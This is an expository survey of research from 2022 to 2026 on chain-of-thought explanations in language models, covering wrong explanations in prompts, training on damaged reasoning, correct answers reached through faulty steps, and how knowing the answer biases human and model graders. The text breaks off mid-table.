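Wrong explanations can raise accuracy if the prompt identifies them as wrong. In *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four solved examples, each with a correct explanation and then one labeled "Wrong Explanation". A program made the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers, equations or names in the correct ones. One example is about a man who writes letters to friends. The correct explanation starts with 3 × 2 = 6 pages a week to each friend and ends with 12 × 52 = 624 pages a year. The shuffled version says he writes 624 pages a week to each friend.

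| Dataset | Answers only | Correct explanations | Correct and labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4 | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 29.5 | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| GSM-Hard | 11.2 | 33.8 | 44.2 |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 69.3 | 67.2 | 81.6 |
| ASDiv | 75.8 | 70.8 | 84.4 |
| Bamboogle | 12.0 | 40.8 | 56.8 |
| StrategyQA | 59.4 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

This doesn't conflict with the earlier experiments, since the model always had a correct explanation to follow. Chia and colleagues suggest that the wrong explanation helps because the contrast shows the model which mistakes to avoid, but their preliminary tests give some reason for doubt. On GSM8K, adding invalid reasoning of the kind shown for Leah's chocolates, which is closest to a mistake someone might make, raised accuracy from 69.2% to 76.0%. Adding an explanation about an unrelated subject, which a model is unlikely to give by mistake,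 raised it more, to 80.2%.

Part of the gain may come from simpler causes, such as the longer prompt or the extra headings. Correct explanations alone lowered accuracy on three of the seven datasets, so the original prompt format may have suited the model poorly. A prompt with two correct explanations per example would help separate these possibilities.

### Combining explanations

A model may also be able to piece together a method from examples that each show only part of it. Ye and colleagues tested this on the letters task with their incomplete explanations. InstructGPT scored 21.5% when the examples left out the individual letters and 68.0% when they left out the joined result. With half the examples of each kind, none of which showed the whole method, it scored 82.0%, almost as high as the 85.0% it scored with complete explanations.

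The effect was much smaller on real problems. For GSM8K problems that need both addition and multiplication, text-davinci-002 scored 50.3% with addition examples, 50.1% with multiplication examples and 52.0% with a mixture.

Based on this, they proposed choosing examples that resemble the new question but not one another. Their procedure adds examples one at a time, and each time picks the candidate c with the highest value of

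λ · S(q, c) − (1 − λ) · max S(c, t)

where q is the new question, S measures the similarity of two questions, and the maximum runs over the examples t already chosen. With λ = 1, only similarity to the new question counts. Lower values put more weight on variety.

With λ = 0.5 and BERTScore as the measure of similarity, a later version of Codex scored as follows:

| Examples | GSM8K | ECQA | E-SNLI |
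|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.6 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Most similar to the question | 66.7 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| Similar but varied | 68.2 | 78.1 | 77.8 |

Variety thus added about two points to the gain from similarity, but it didn't help text-davinci-002 on E-SNLI, where the score dropped from 78.7% to 78.2% with the same measure.

### Explanations that help without making sense

People wrote or damaged the explanations in the studies above, but Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023), in *FLamE*, found that a model's own bad explanations can help another model. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 16 solved E-SNLI examples per label, then had it write three explanations for each new pair of sentences, one supporting each label. RoBERTa, a much smaller model, scored the labels for the pair once with each explanation and chose the label with the highest single score.

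This system labelled 84.3% of the pairs correctly. The best comparison system, GPT-3 fine-tuned without explanations, reached 78.6%. But when three authors graded the explanations for 20 pairs, only 45% of those written for the correct label supported it. Only 58.3% passed a looser test of whether the explanation showed an understanding of the first sentence.

The explanations usually contained a phrase typical of the label. Explanations for "neither" often contain the words "not know", and 95% of the explanations for correct labels had phrasing that matched the label. To test whether this phrasing was enough for the system to choose a label, the researchers replaced nouns and some verbs at random, which turns "The man is smiling, not frowning" into something like "The sailor is creating, not working". The system changed its label in only 4.5% of cases.

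They take this as evidence that the typical phrases produce the improvement. But RoBERTa still had the original sentences, so it may often have made little use of the explanations. The researchers also averaged in a version of the classifier that never receives explanations, which makes the system less sensitive to them. Removing only the typical phrases would be a more direct test. Either way, accuracy rose by almost six points with explanations that mostly failed as justifications.

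### Training on damaged reasoning

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied training rather than prompting. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, they asked what examples must contain for a model to learn the long reasoning of models like o1.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions by a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, and then repeated the training with damaged versions of those solutions. Some versions had changes to the content of the steps, and others had changes to their structure. The scores are averages over four sets of competition and other mathematics problems.

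| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| Words like "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5 |
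| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that content has little effect. After training on shuffled steps, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider. As in the prompting experiments, it reproduced the disorder of its examples.

The results support a more modest conclusion, that a model can learn a good deal from reasoning with many local errors if the steps still follow one another. Training on correct solutions added 9.6 points and training on wrong ones added 6.4, a third less. A solution with a wrong answer may still contain many sound steps. Randomising 70% of the digits removed almost half of the gain. Randomising all of them did more damage than any change to the structure, and shuffling a third of the steps was no worse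 than randomising 70% of the digits.

Even good examples in the prompt can lower the accuracy of models that already write such long reasoning. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, high-quality solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to problems closely matched to each test question. Accuracy fell for every model on both AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%.

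They give two causes: the models copy steps from a problem that only looks similar and fail to carry over the method. One of their cases of copying is doubtful because the step in question is correct. A model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example in the prompt split the same digits into two groups with sums of around 18, and the model then stated that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11, which with these digits can only be 0, so each sum must be 18. The model may still have copied the number without a reason.

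Examples helped again when the model first compared the example problem with the new one, noted which techniques should carry over, and then solved the new problem without seeing the example's solution. This procedure raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME from 34.0% to 48.0%.

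## 2022 to 2026: correct answers reached by faulty steps in mathematics and puzzles

When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's right answers to grade-school problems in 2022, they found faulty reasoning behind only one or two. Later studies of harder problems, and of models trained to get final answers right, found much higher rates of faulty reasoning behind right answers. Several of these papers call such an answer a "false positive".

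In mathematics, the strength of the link between sound reasoning and correct answers depends largely on how often faulty steps still lead to a correct answer, because fully sound reasoning can't end in a wrong one.

### How a wrong step can lead to a right answer

A long solution has many points at which an error can stop affecting the final answer. Later steps might not use the incorrect number, or a second error may cancel the first. The model may also abandon its derivation and give an answer that it has memorized or guessed.

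Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, print a solution by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that contains an error of this kind. The problem defines positive whole numbers a, b, c, d and so on by

∛2 = a + 1/(b + 1/(c + 1/(d + …)))

and asks for b. The model reasons as follows:

1. ∛2 is about 1.25992, so a = 1.
2. Subtracting 1 and taking the reciprocal gives b + 1/(c + …) = 1/(∛2 − 1).
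3. Since (∛2 − 1)(∛4 + ∛2 + 1) = 2 − 1 = 1, the right-hand side equals ∛4 + ∛2 + 1.
4. This is about 3.31758, so b = 3.

The number in step 4 is wrong. The sum is 1.58740 + 1.25992 + 1, or about 3.84732. The answer is still right because b is only the whole part, and any number from 3 up to 4 gives the same b. If the problem had asked for c, the same error would have made the answer wrong. The true remainder, 0.84732, has a reciprocal of about 1.18, so c = 1, while the model's remainder of 0.31758 would have given c = 3.

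Other solutions leave out the derivation. On a competition problem about overlapping sets, Llama-3.1-70B wrote seven headed steps such as "Derive a formula for the sum of intersection sizes", described what it would do in each, and gave the correct answer, 245, without calculating anything. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was asked to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. It assumed the quadratic's values at three points, got 17, and confirmed that its quadratic meets the condition. This proves that 17 is possible but doesn't rule out a larger value.

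A wrong method can also succeed by coincidence. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, describe a problem in which a three-part move is applied to a point six times, and the solver must find where the point started. Their model mistook each part for a whole move, so it undid two moves instead of six. It still found the right point, because every two moves return a point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same result as undoing six.

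### Training on answers and training on steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K in several ways to measure how training affects such errors. They reported both the share of problems with a wrong final answer and the share of right answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step.

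For the second rate, human raters with a reference solution checked 200 correct answers from each trained model. They looked for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

One version learned only from final answers. Starting from a prompt with five worked examples, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers trained it on those with the right final answer, then repeated the cycle. Another version learned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer.

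Uesato and colleagues also trained separate models, here called scorers, to rate solutions. One kind learned to predict whether the final answer would be right, and the other learned from human labels on individual steps. A scorer could help choose among the 96 solutions at test time or replace the final answer as the training signal.

All figures in the table are percentages. The lower end of each range counts a solution as faulty only if both raters found a mistake, and the upper end counts it if either did.

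| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | most common answer | 23.5 | 19.8 | 7.9–31.7 |
| Human solutions | most common answer | 22.3 | 11.4 | 4.8–18.0 |
| Human solutions, then final answers | most common answer | 20.2 | 12.1 | 4.6–19.6 |
| Final answers | answer scorer | 16.6 | 12.4 | 2.1–22.8 |
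| Human solutions | answer scorer | 14.8 | 4.4 | 0.6–8.3 |
| Human solutions, then final answers | answer scorer | 14.2 | 3.7 | 0.5–6.9 |
| Human solutions | step scorer | 14.1 | 3.5 | 0.5–6.5 |
| Answer scorer | answer scorer | 13.8 | 5.5 | 2.6–8.4 |
| Human solutions, then answer scorer | answer scorer | 12.7 | 3.4 | 0.0–6.8 |
| Human solutions, then step scorer | step scorer | 12.9 | 3.8 | 0.5–7.1 |

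The first two versions got about the same number of answers right, but faulty reasoning was nearly twice as common after training on final answers. If every wrong answer has a mistake in its reasoning, these rates imply that about 39% of solutions with a mistake still have the right answer after training on final answers, compared with 28% after training on human solutions.

The likely reason is that training on final answers reinforces every solution with a right answer equally, even if its steps are faulty. If careless steps reach the right answer as often as careful ones, the training doesn't favour the careful ones. In one example, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses every two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two. The answer, 12, is right, so the training would have rewarded the solution.

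However, training on final answers did little harm to a model that had already learned from human solutions. The model's rate of faulty reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1% without a scorer, a statistically insignificant change, and from 4.4% to 3.7% with one. Final answers were also enough to train a useful scorer. The scorer's ratings of steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had learned from only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a wrong step is less likely to spoil the result.

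They also let some models decline the 30% of questions on which the scorer was least confident. This cut the rate of wrong answers to about a fifth of its earlier level for models trained on human solutions, but only to about a third for the one trained on final answers. Perhaps the scorer had less evidence to judge by when right answers often came with bad steps, though the researchers say this needs more investigation.

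### More faults on harder problems

GSM8K problems are short and fairly easy. Wang and colleagues tested three general-purpose Llama models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and three Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 to 72 billion. They used 100 problems from MATH, 90 from the AIME competitions of 2022 to 2024, and 100 from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Human annotators looked for four kinds of error in solutions with right answers:

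- a jump in reasoning, which leaves out essential steps or calculations
- a logical error, such as a misapplied theorem or an unjustified assumption
- a calculation error
- a conceptual error, which misreads a definition or the problem itself

For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the share of right answers with faulty reasoning rose with benchmark difficulty. On AIME, this share was much higher for the Llama models than for the Qwen-Math models. Even the smallest Qwen-Math model had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B, which made more jumps in reasoning and logical errors, so size alone doesn't make the reasoning behind right answers more reliable.

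Mang and colleagues counted the errors in solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained only on final answers. They collected 680 solutions, four for each of 170 questions from four benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of error types. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then checked every solution and revised the list where it didn't fit. They discarded five questions, mostly because they couldn't judge the solutions with confidence.

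| Type of fault | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | after confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
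| Irrelevant error | finds x = −5 instead of 5, but only the absolute value matters | 15 |

These add up to 131 solutions. In a separate comparison of human and automatic labels, the annotators found faulty steps in 152 of the model's 403 solutions with correct answers, or 38%. The paper doesn't explain the difference between 131 and 152. Either way, the rate is far above those on GSM8K. Some of the faults are minor, such as a missing check for division by zero, which is easy to add. A miracle step is more serious because it leaves the answer without an argument to support it.

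The same labels show how the rate varies between benchmarks. These counts include a second version of the model, trained in a different way:

| Benchmark | Right answers | Faulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 316 | 44 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 107 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 | 53% |

The order doesn't follow difficulty exactly, since AMC is an easier competition than AIME, but this may be chance because there were only 71 right answers on AIME. The gap between MATH500 and the other three is much clearer. As problems get harder, sound solutions probably become rare faster than remembered or guessed answers, which don't depend on getting every step right.

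Larger models make such errors too. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which the small model had reached right answers only through faulty reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025, all of which now have successors. Human annotators found faulty reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 12 of 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini. On one geometry question, all four models overlooked that four points on a line could come in a different order. The rates are probably lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions that tend to produce faulty solutions. Some of o4-mini's explanations were too brief to judge with confidence.

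### Drawing many solutions

Researchers often let a model try a problem many times. One common measure, Pass@N, counts a problem as solved if at least one of N solutions has the right final answer, so more tries make a lucky success more likely. Suppose a model can't properly solve a problem but has a 1% chance of reaching the right answer on each try. With 256 independent tries, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. An automatic check would then count the problem as solved, even though a person reading the solutions would see that the model hadn't properly solved it.

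Wang and colleagues found correct answers with faulty reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-72B's solutions to AIME problems. Under automatic scoring, Pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N solutions is correct, was far higher than Best-of-N, in which a scorer picks one of the N solutions. The two measures were much closer when people also checked the reasoning. A better scorer would therefore improve accuracy less than the automatic results suggest, because on many problems none of the solutions with the right answer is sound. With Best-of-N and other selection methods, both automatic and manual accuracy generally rose as N grew, but a gap between them remained.

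Mang and colleagues tested their small model on AIME 2024 and used Gemini to judge its reasoning. With 1,024 tries per problem, the model reached the right answer at least once on 57.9% of problems, but produced a solution that Gemini accepted on only 26.7%. So on more than half of the problems the model answered correctly at least once, Gemini rejected the reasoning behind every right answer.

Faulty steps that reach correct answers also affect self-training when developers keep every solution with the right answer. On the hardest problems, a large share of these solutions may be faulty, and the next version of the model learns from them. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a model may learn the answers more than the methods.

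### Remembered answers

To test whether miracle steps come from memory, Mang and colleagues made their model give a final answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The share was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty solution.

Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain most of this, because AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and OlympiadBench answers include formulas and functions. The problems and their answers may have been in the training data, or the model may have learned enough about such problems to narrow down the possible answers. Mang and colleagues favour memory as a major cause but acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. The corresponding figure for problems that the model solved soundly would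 help test this explanation, since easy problems may also have high rates.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions in which the remembered answer is wrong. In one riddle, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and without getting wet, and the familiar answer is that the river is frozen. In an altered version, the day is hot and rainy and the dog crosses "without getting a single fur wet", so a better answer is that the dog is bald. Leading models were nearly perfect on the original puzzles, but the best of them, OpenAI's o3, solved only 89 of the 149 altered ones. Recalling an answer can therefore make a model right on a familiar problem even when its reasoning is faulty, but wrong on an unfamiliar one.

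The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the individual steps in solutions by five open models. It labelled less than 6% of steps "fortuitous correctness", meaning a correct conclusion drawn from a flawed premise, and found wrong conclusions in roughly 25 to 35%. These are shares of steps, so they can't be compared with the shares of right answers above. They are also rough, especially the smaller figure, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only about 71% of the time.

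A model that has memorized the answer to a problem still has to produce the steps that lead to it. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) created a similar situation by giving the correct answer to four models, including o4-mini and the newer GPT-5.4-nano, and asking for the reasoning. An automatic tool, ROSCOE, rated the reasoning on 125 problems from each of four datasets.

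On GSM8K, the ratings fell slightly for all four models, typically by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On E-SNLI and a reading comprehension dataset, they showed no consistent change. Ratings rose for all four models only on CosmosQA, a set of commonsense questions. There, the tool compares the reasoning with text that contains the correct answer, so a model can raise its rating by repeating the answer it was given. In a second test, the models had to find wrong steps in existing solutions. Knowing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and a negligible difference in the remaining one.

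The pilot suggests that knowing the answer isn't enough to make a model explain it better. Ling and colleagues go further and conclude that flaws in reasoning don't come from uncertainty about the answer, which is too strong because the ratings don't directly test whether each step is valid. These models also probably solve most GSM8K problems without help, in which case telling them the answer removes little uncertainty.

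### Rewarding the reasoning

Mang and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen3-4B to reason well, not just answer correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, with credit for things like checking conditions and connecting each step to the next. Another small model learned to score solutions as Gemini would, and its scores replaced the correctness of the final answer as the reward.

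With 1,024 tries per problem on AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one solution that Gemini accepted rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The share with at least one right answer also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%, so the gap between the two shares narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points.

With four solutions per question, the model trained on final answers produced 403 solutions with right answers, of which human labelers judged 251 sound and 152 faulty. The model trained on rubrics produced 457, of which they judged 304 sound and 153 faulty. Rubric training thus added 53 sound solutions and left the number of faulty ones almost unchanged. The faulty share fell from 38% to 33%, but this difference could be due to chance.

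The kinds of fault changed more. In a larger set of solutions judged by Gemini, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to the longer solutions. For example, the rubric-trained model properly solved the problem about the moving point by using the fact that two moves cancel out. It then made an error in an unnecessary final check, so Mang and colleagues counted the solution as faulty.

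The 71% may overstate the improvement, because these counts exclude every solution that Gemini gave full marks on the rubric. The training pushes the model towards full marks, so some solutions may have dropped out of the count while still being faulty.

### How strict the grader is

A rate of faulty reasoning is hard to interpret without knowing the grading standard. In Uesato and colleagues' study, the rate for the model trained on final answers was 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. For the model with the lowest rate, 3.4%, the two raters never found fault with the same solution. The difference between the first two training methods is probably real, but the small differences among the best models could easily come from the raters.

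In Mang and colleagues' comparison, Gemini rejected 388 of 859 solutions with correct answers (45%), while human annotators rejected 304 (35%). Gemini missed only nine of the solutions that people rejected, but it also rejected 93 that people accepted. This doesn't fit the paper's claim that Gemini makes "very few spurious accusations".

Even a written rule leaves room for judgement. Wang and colleagues let their annotators ignore minor errors that don't affect the final answer. The wrong decimal in the cube-root solution seems to be such an error, yet Wang and colleagues present it as an example of faulty reasoning.

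Most of these models worked without solved examples in the prompt. Mang and colleagues told theirs to reason step by step, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also used zero-shot prompts. Uesato and colleagues, however, list a rate of 14.0% for PaLM 540B prompted with worked examples, which they credit to two earlier papers, one of them by Wei and colleagues. That figure may describe LaMDA instead, because Wei and colleagues read 50 LaMDA solutions with correct answers, and up to 7 of them (14%) were faulty if minor imperfections count. If so, the same 50 solutions have produced rates of 2%, 4% and 14%, depending on what counts as a fault.

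## 2022 to 2026: whether graders judge the reasoning or the answer

An explanation's grade can depend on whether the answer is right, as well as on how strict the grader is. A grader who ignored the steps and marked explanations good when the answer was right and bad when it was wrong would produce an agreement rate of 100% and a phi of 1 for any model, even one that wrote nonsense before every answer. Real graders don't go that far, but any who let the answer influence their grades will make explanation quality seem to track accuracy more closely than it does.

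### How people rate and use explanations

In pilot studies for *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2022), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues found it hard to avoid a bias against explanations when they disagreed with the model's answer. For the main study, they therefore gave GPT-3 the correct label for every question, along with 8 to 24 solved examples, and had it write only the explanation.

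Crowdworkers then saw each question with its correct label and compared GPT-3's explanation with a human-written one from an existing dataset. They could choose either explanation or call it a tie. Three workers judged each of 250 pairs per dataset. CoS-E and ECQA both contain explanations for questions from the same commonsense quiz. The table gives the workers' choices as percentages.

| Dataset | Who wrote the explanations in the prompt | Human preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred |
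|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | crowdworkers | 20.3 | 34.9 | 44.8 |
| | the researchers | 7.2 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| ECQA | crowdworkers | 52.7 | 12.9 | 34.4 |
| | the researchers | 44.5 | 9.7 | 45.7 |
| E-SNLI | crowdworkers | 63.6 | 11.6 | 24.8 |
| | the researchers | 49.6 | 9.7 | 40.7 |

According to the paper's summary, workers "often prefer" GPT-3's explanations, but this clearly holds only for CoS-E, where many of the human explanations are ungrammatical. One reads, in full, "being employed applying for job". The prompt made a large difference. When workers compared GPT-3's two versions directly on CoS-E, they chose the version prompted with the researchers' explanations 79.6% of the time and the other 6.9% of the time.

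The workers often disagreed, scoring between 0.2 and 0.5 on an agreement scale like kappa. In a separate test, all three workers accepted only 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations for the commonsense questions and 31.5% of those for sentence pairs. Acceptance correlated more with good grammar (0.31) than with support for the label (0.22) or factuality (0.17), though all three correlations were weak.

Giving GPT-3 the correct labels dealt with the bias but left no wrong answers to compare, so these ratings can't show whether good explanations go with right answers. In an extra check, however, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3 could write competitive explanations for the correct label even on questions it had answered wrongly by itself. So a model might explain an answer well even if it would not have chosen that answer.

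Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, judged explanations by their effect on people's answers instead of asking for opinions about quality. Five people answered each question, read a model's explanation, and answered again. The researchers took the majority answer each time. They called an explanation useful if the majority answer went from wrong to right, and not useful if it was wrong at the end. If it was right both times, they marked the explanation "unsure", since it may have made no difference.

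They tested GPT-3 and two sizes of Google's T5 model. These are the results on StrategyQA, in per cent:

| Model | Model's accuracy | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 67.0 | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | 60.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 |
| T5-3B | 56.7 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 46.7 |

The most accurate model gave the fewest useful explanations and the most unhelpful ones. T5-Large also had the highest accuracy and the largest number of unhelpful explanations on OBQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

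Joshi and colleagues measured the link between right answers and useful explanations within each model's answers. They used Theil's U, the share of the uncertainty about one thing that disappears once you know another. For all models together, it was 0.036 on StrategyQA and 0.022 on OBQA, which they describe as close to no link. But Theil's U is low even for moderate links. The invented table of 100 answers used earlier to introduce phi has a phi of 0.36 but a Theil's U of only about 0.1. GPT-3's value on StrategyQA was 0.111, so the link may not have been negligible for that model. T5-Large's value was 0.005.

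A useful explanation can also be unsound. When asked whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, the model explained that the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s and Capone was born in 1888. The date for the Harlem Renaissance is wrong by more than two centuries, but the explanation counted as useful because it led people to the correct answer, "yes".

### Physicists and models label the first error

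Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions from three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects. The researchers selected questions that have an exact answer and need several steps of reasoning, then dropped 11 of them, including some that were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. Each model wrote one solution in numbered steps for each of the remaining 79 questions, for a total of 237.

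Every solution received two separate labels, one for whether the final answer is right and one for which step, if any, contains the first error. An error is any false claim about the problem, the physics, the mathematics or the solution's own earlier steps. It counts even if the model later corrects it or never uses it. A missing justification alone doesn't count as an error.

Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, and GPT-5.5 generated arguments against those labels. Claude was then given these arguments, along with labels GPT-5.5 had produced independently, and gave a final verdict. GPT-5.5 therefore helped label its own solutions. The lead author combined the physicists' labels with Claude's final ones and settled disagreements without seeing which source had proposed which label.

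| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error in the steps | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| Error in the steps | 24 | 83 | 107 |
| Total | 154 | 83 | 237 |

About 16% of the right answers had faulty reasoning (24 of 154), and about 22% of the faulty solutions had the right answer (24 of 107). The correlation between sound reasoning and right answers (phi) is about 0.81, far higher than for InstructGPT's explanations in 2022.

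However, much of this link follows from how the solutions were labelled. A wrong answer to a well-posed question is itself a false claim, so the labelling almost guarantees that no error-free solution has a wrong answer. The exceptions would be sound solutions that disagree with a bad answer key, and the researchers had removed most chances for those by dropping questions and correcting the key for 14 of the 79 they kept. When no error-free solution has a wrong answer, phi is 0.81, the highest value possible with 130 error-free solutions and 154 right answers.

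The 24 is therefore the informative number, and it depends on what counts as an error. Eight were errors the model made in an exploratory attempt or repaired before its conclusion. Seven were in side remarks, and another seven were calculation or algebra mistakes that didn't change the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.

In one of those two, the question was how a mute on a violin's bridge changes a resonance frequency of the instrument. The model answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude decreases. The mute's added mass does lower the frequency, so the answer was right. In the other, the model had to count the values in a set that are below 14. It wrongly claimed that two of them were equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right.

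If only those two counted as faulty, the rate among right answers would fall from 16% to about 1%, and phi would rise to 0.98. But phi could already be too high without this change. The labellers knew the correct answers, and Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made them more likely to miss subtle errors in solutions with right answers. If they missed as many of these faulty solutions as they found, there would be 48 in total and phi would be about 0.66.

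### What graders do when they know the answer

*BiasScope* (2026) has a name for the way a model grader can be lenient towards right answers. It defines "fallacy-oversight bias" as a tendency to look only at whether the conclusion is correct and overlook logical fallacies on the way to it. Yeadon and colleagues measured something close to this by having eight models look for the first error in each of the 237 solutions. They varied what the graders knew:

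| Correct answer | Balanced accuracy | Found the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 0.637 | 26.1% |
| Shown as an unverified suggestion | 0.712 | 29.1% |
| Shown and certified as correct | 0.796 | 37.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty solutions that a grader flags and the share of clean solutions that it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The last column covers only the 107 faulty solutions.

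The graders seem to improve a lot when they know the answer, but a program that only compared final answers with the key and flagged mismatches would do better still. It would flag 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and pass all 130 clean ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888.

The improvement came almost entirely from solutions with wrong answers, where the share that graders flagged rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 right answers with faulty reasoning, the share flagged fell from about 52% to 44%. The 95% confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so the graders may not have become worse, but there is no evidence that they became better, even though the prompt had warned them that a correct answer can follow a false step.

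The effect on the apparent link between reasoning and accuracy is large. Applying the eight graders' average rates to the 237 solutions gives roughly these counts:

| Correct answer | Passed, right | Passed, wrong | Flagged, right | Flagged, wrong | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 97 | 29 | 57 | 54 | 0.27 |
| Certified | 112 | 4 | 42 | 79 | 0.65 |

Both rows cover the same solutions. A study that measured reasoning quality by these graders' verdicts would find a weak or strong link with correctness depending on whether the graders were shown the answers.

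Solutions with right and wrong answers could differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran a test with seven of the graders that changed only the answer presented as correct. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they told the graders that the solution's own answer was correct. The rate of flagging was 65.9 percentage points lower than when the graders saw the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they saw no answer.

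In 177 cases, a grader identified the exact step containing the error when the answer was hidden. Graders passed only 2 of these solutions when shown the true answer, but 98 when shown a false answer that matched the solution. The two best graders, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were no more resistant to the false answer than the others. Fable 5's flagging rate fell from 83% with the answer hidden to 19% with the false answer shown.

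The opposite swap used 50 clean solutions with correct answers. The researchers told the grader that a wrong answer, which another model had given to the same question, was correct. Flagging rose by 0.580 compared with showing the true answer. In 165 of the 199 newly flagged cases, the grader blamed a step in the middle of the solution rather than its conclusion, so a reader of those verdicts would think the grader had found a mistake in the physics. *The Silent Judge* (2025) similarly reports that in other grading tasks, information about who wrote a response and when influenced model judges, but their stated reasons often didn't mention it.

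A grader can reasonably give the answer some weight. In this set, 45% of all solutions contain an error but only 16% of those with right answers do, so a match with a trustworthy answer key is good evidence that a solution has no errors. But if grades already reflect that evidence, comparing them with answers is partly circular.

### When the reasoning sways the verdict on the answer

The reasoning can also influence how graders judge the answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had model judges decide, without an answer key, whether answers were right. The judges saw either the answer alone or the answer with the long reasoning that came before it.

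Qwen3-8B answered 23.2% of 500 factual questions correctly. The table shows, in per cent, how two judges assessed its answers. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accepted | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
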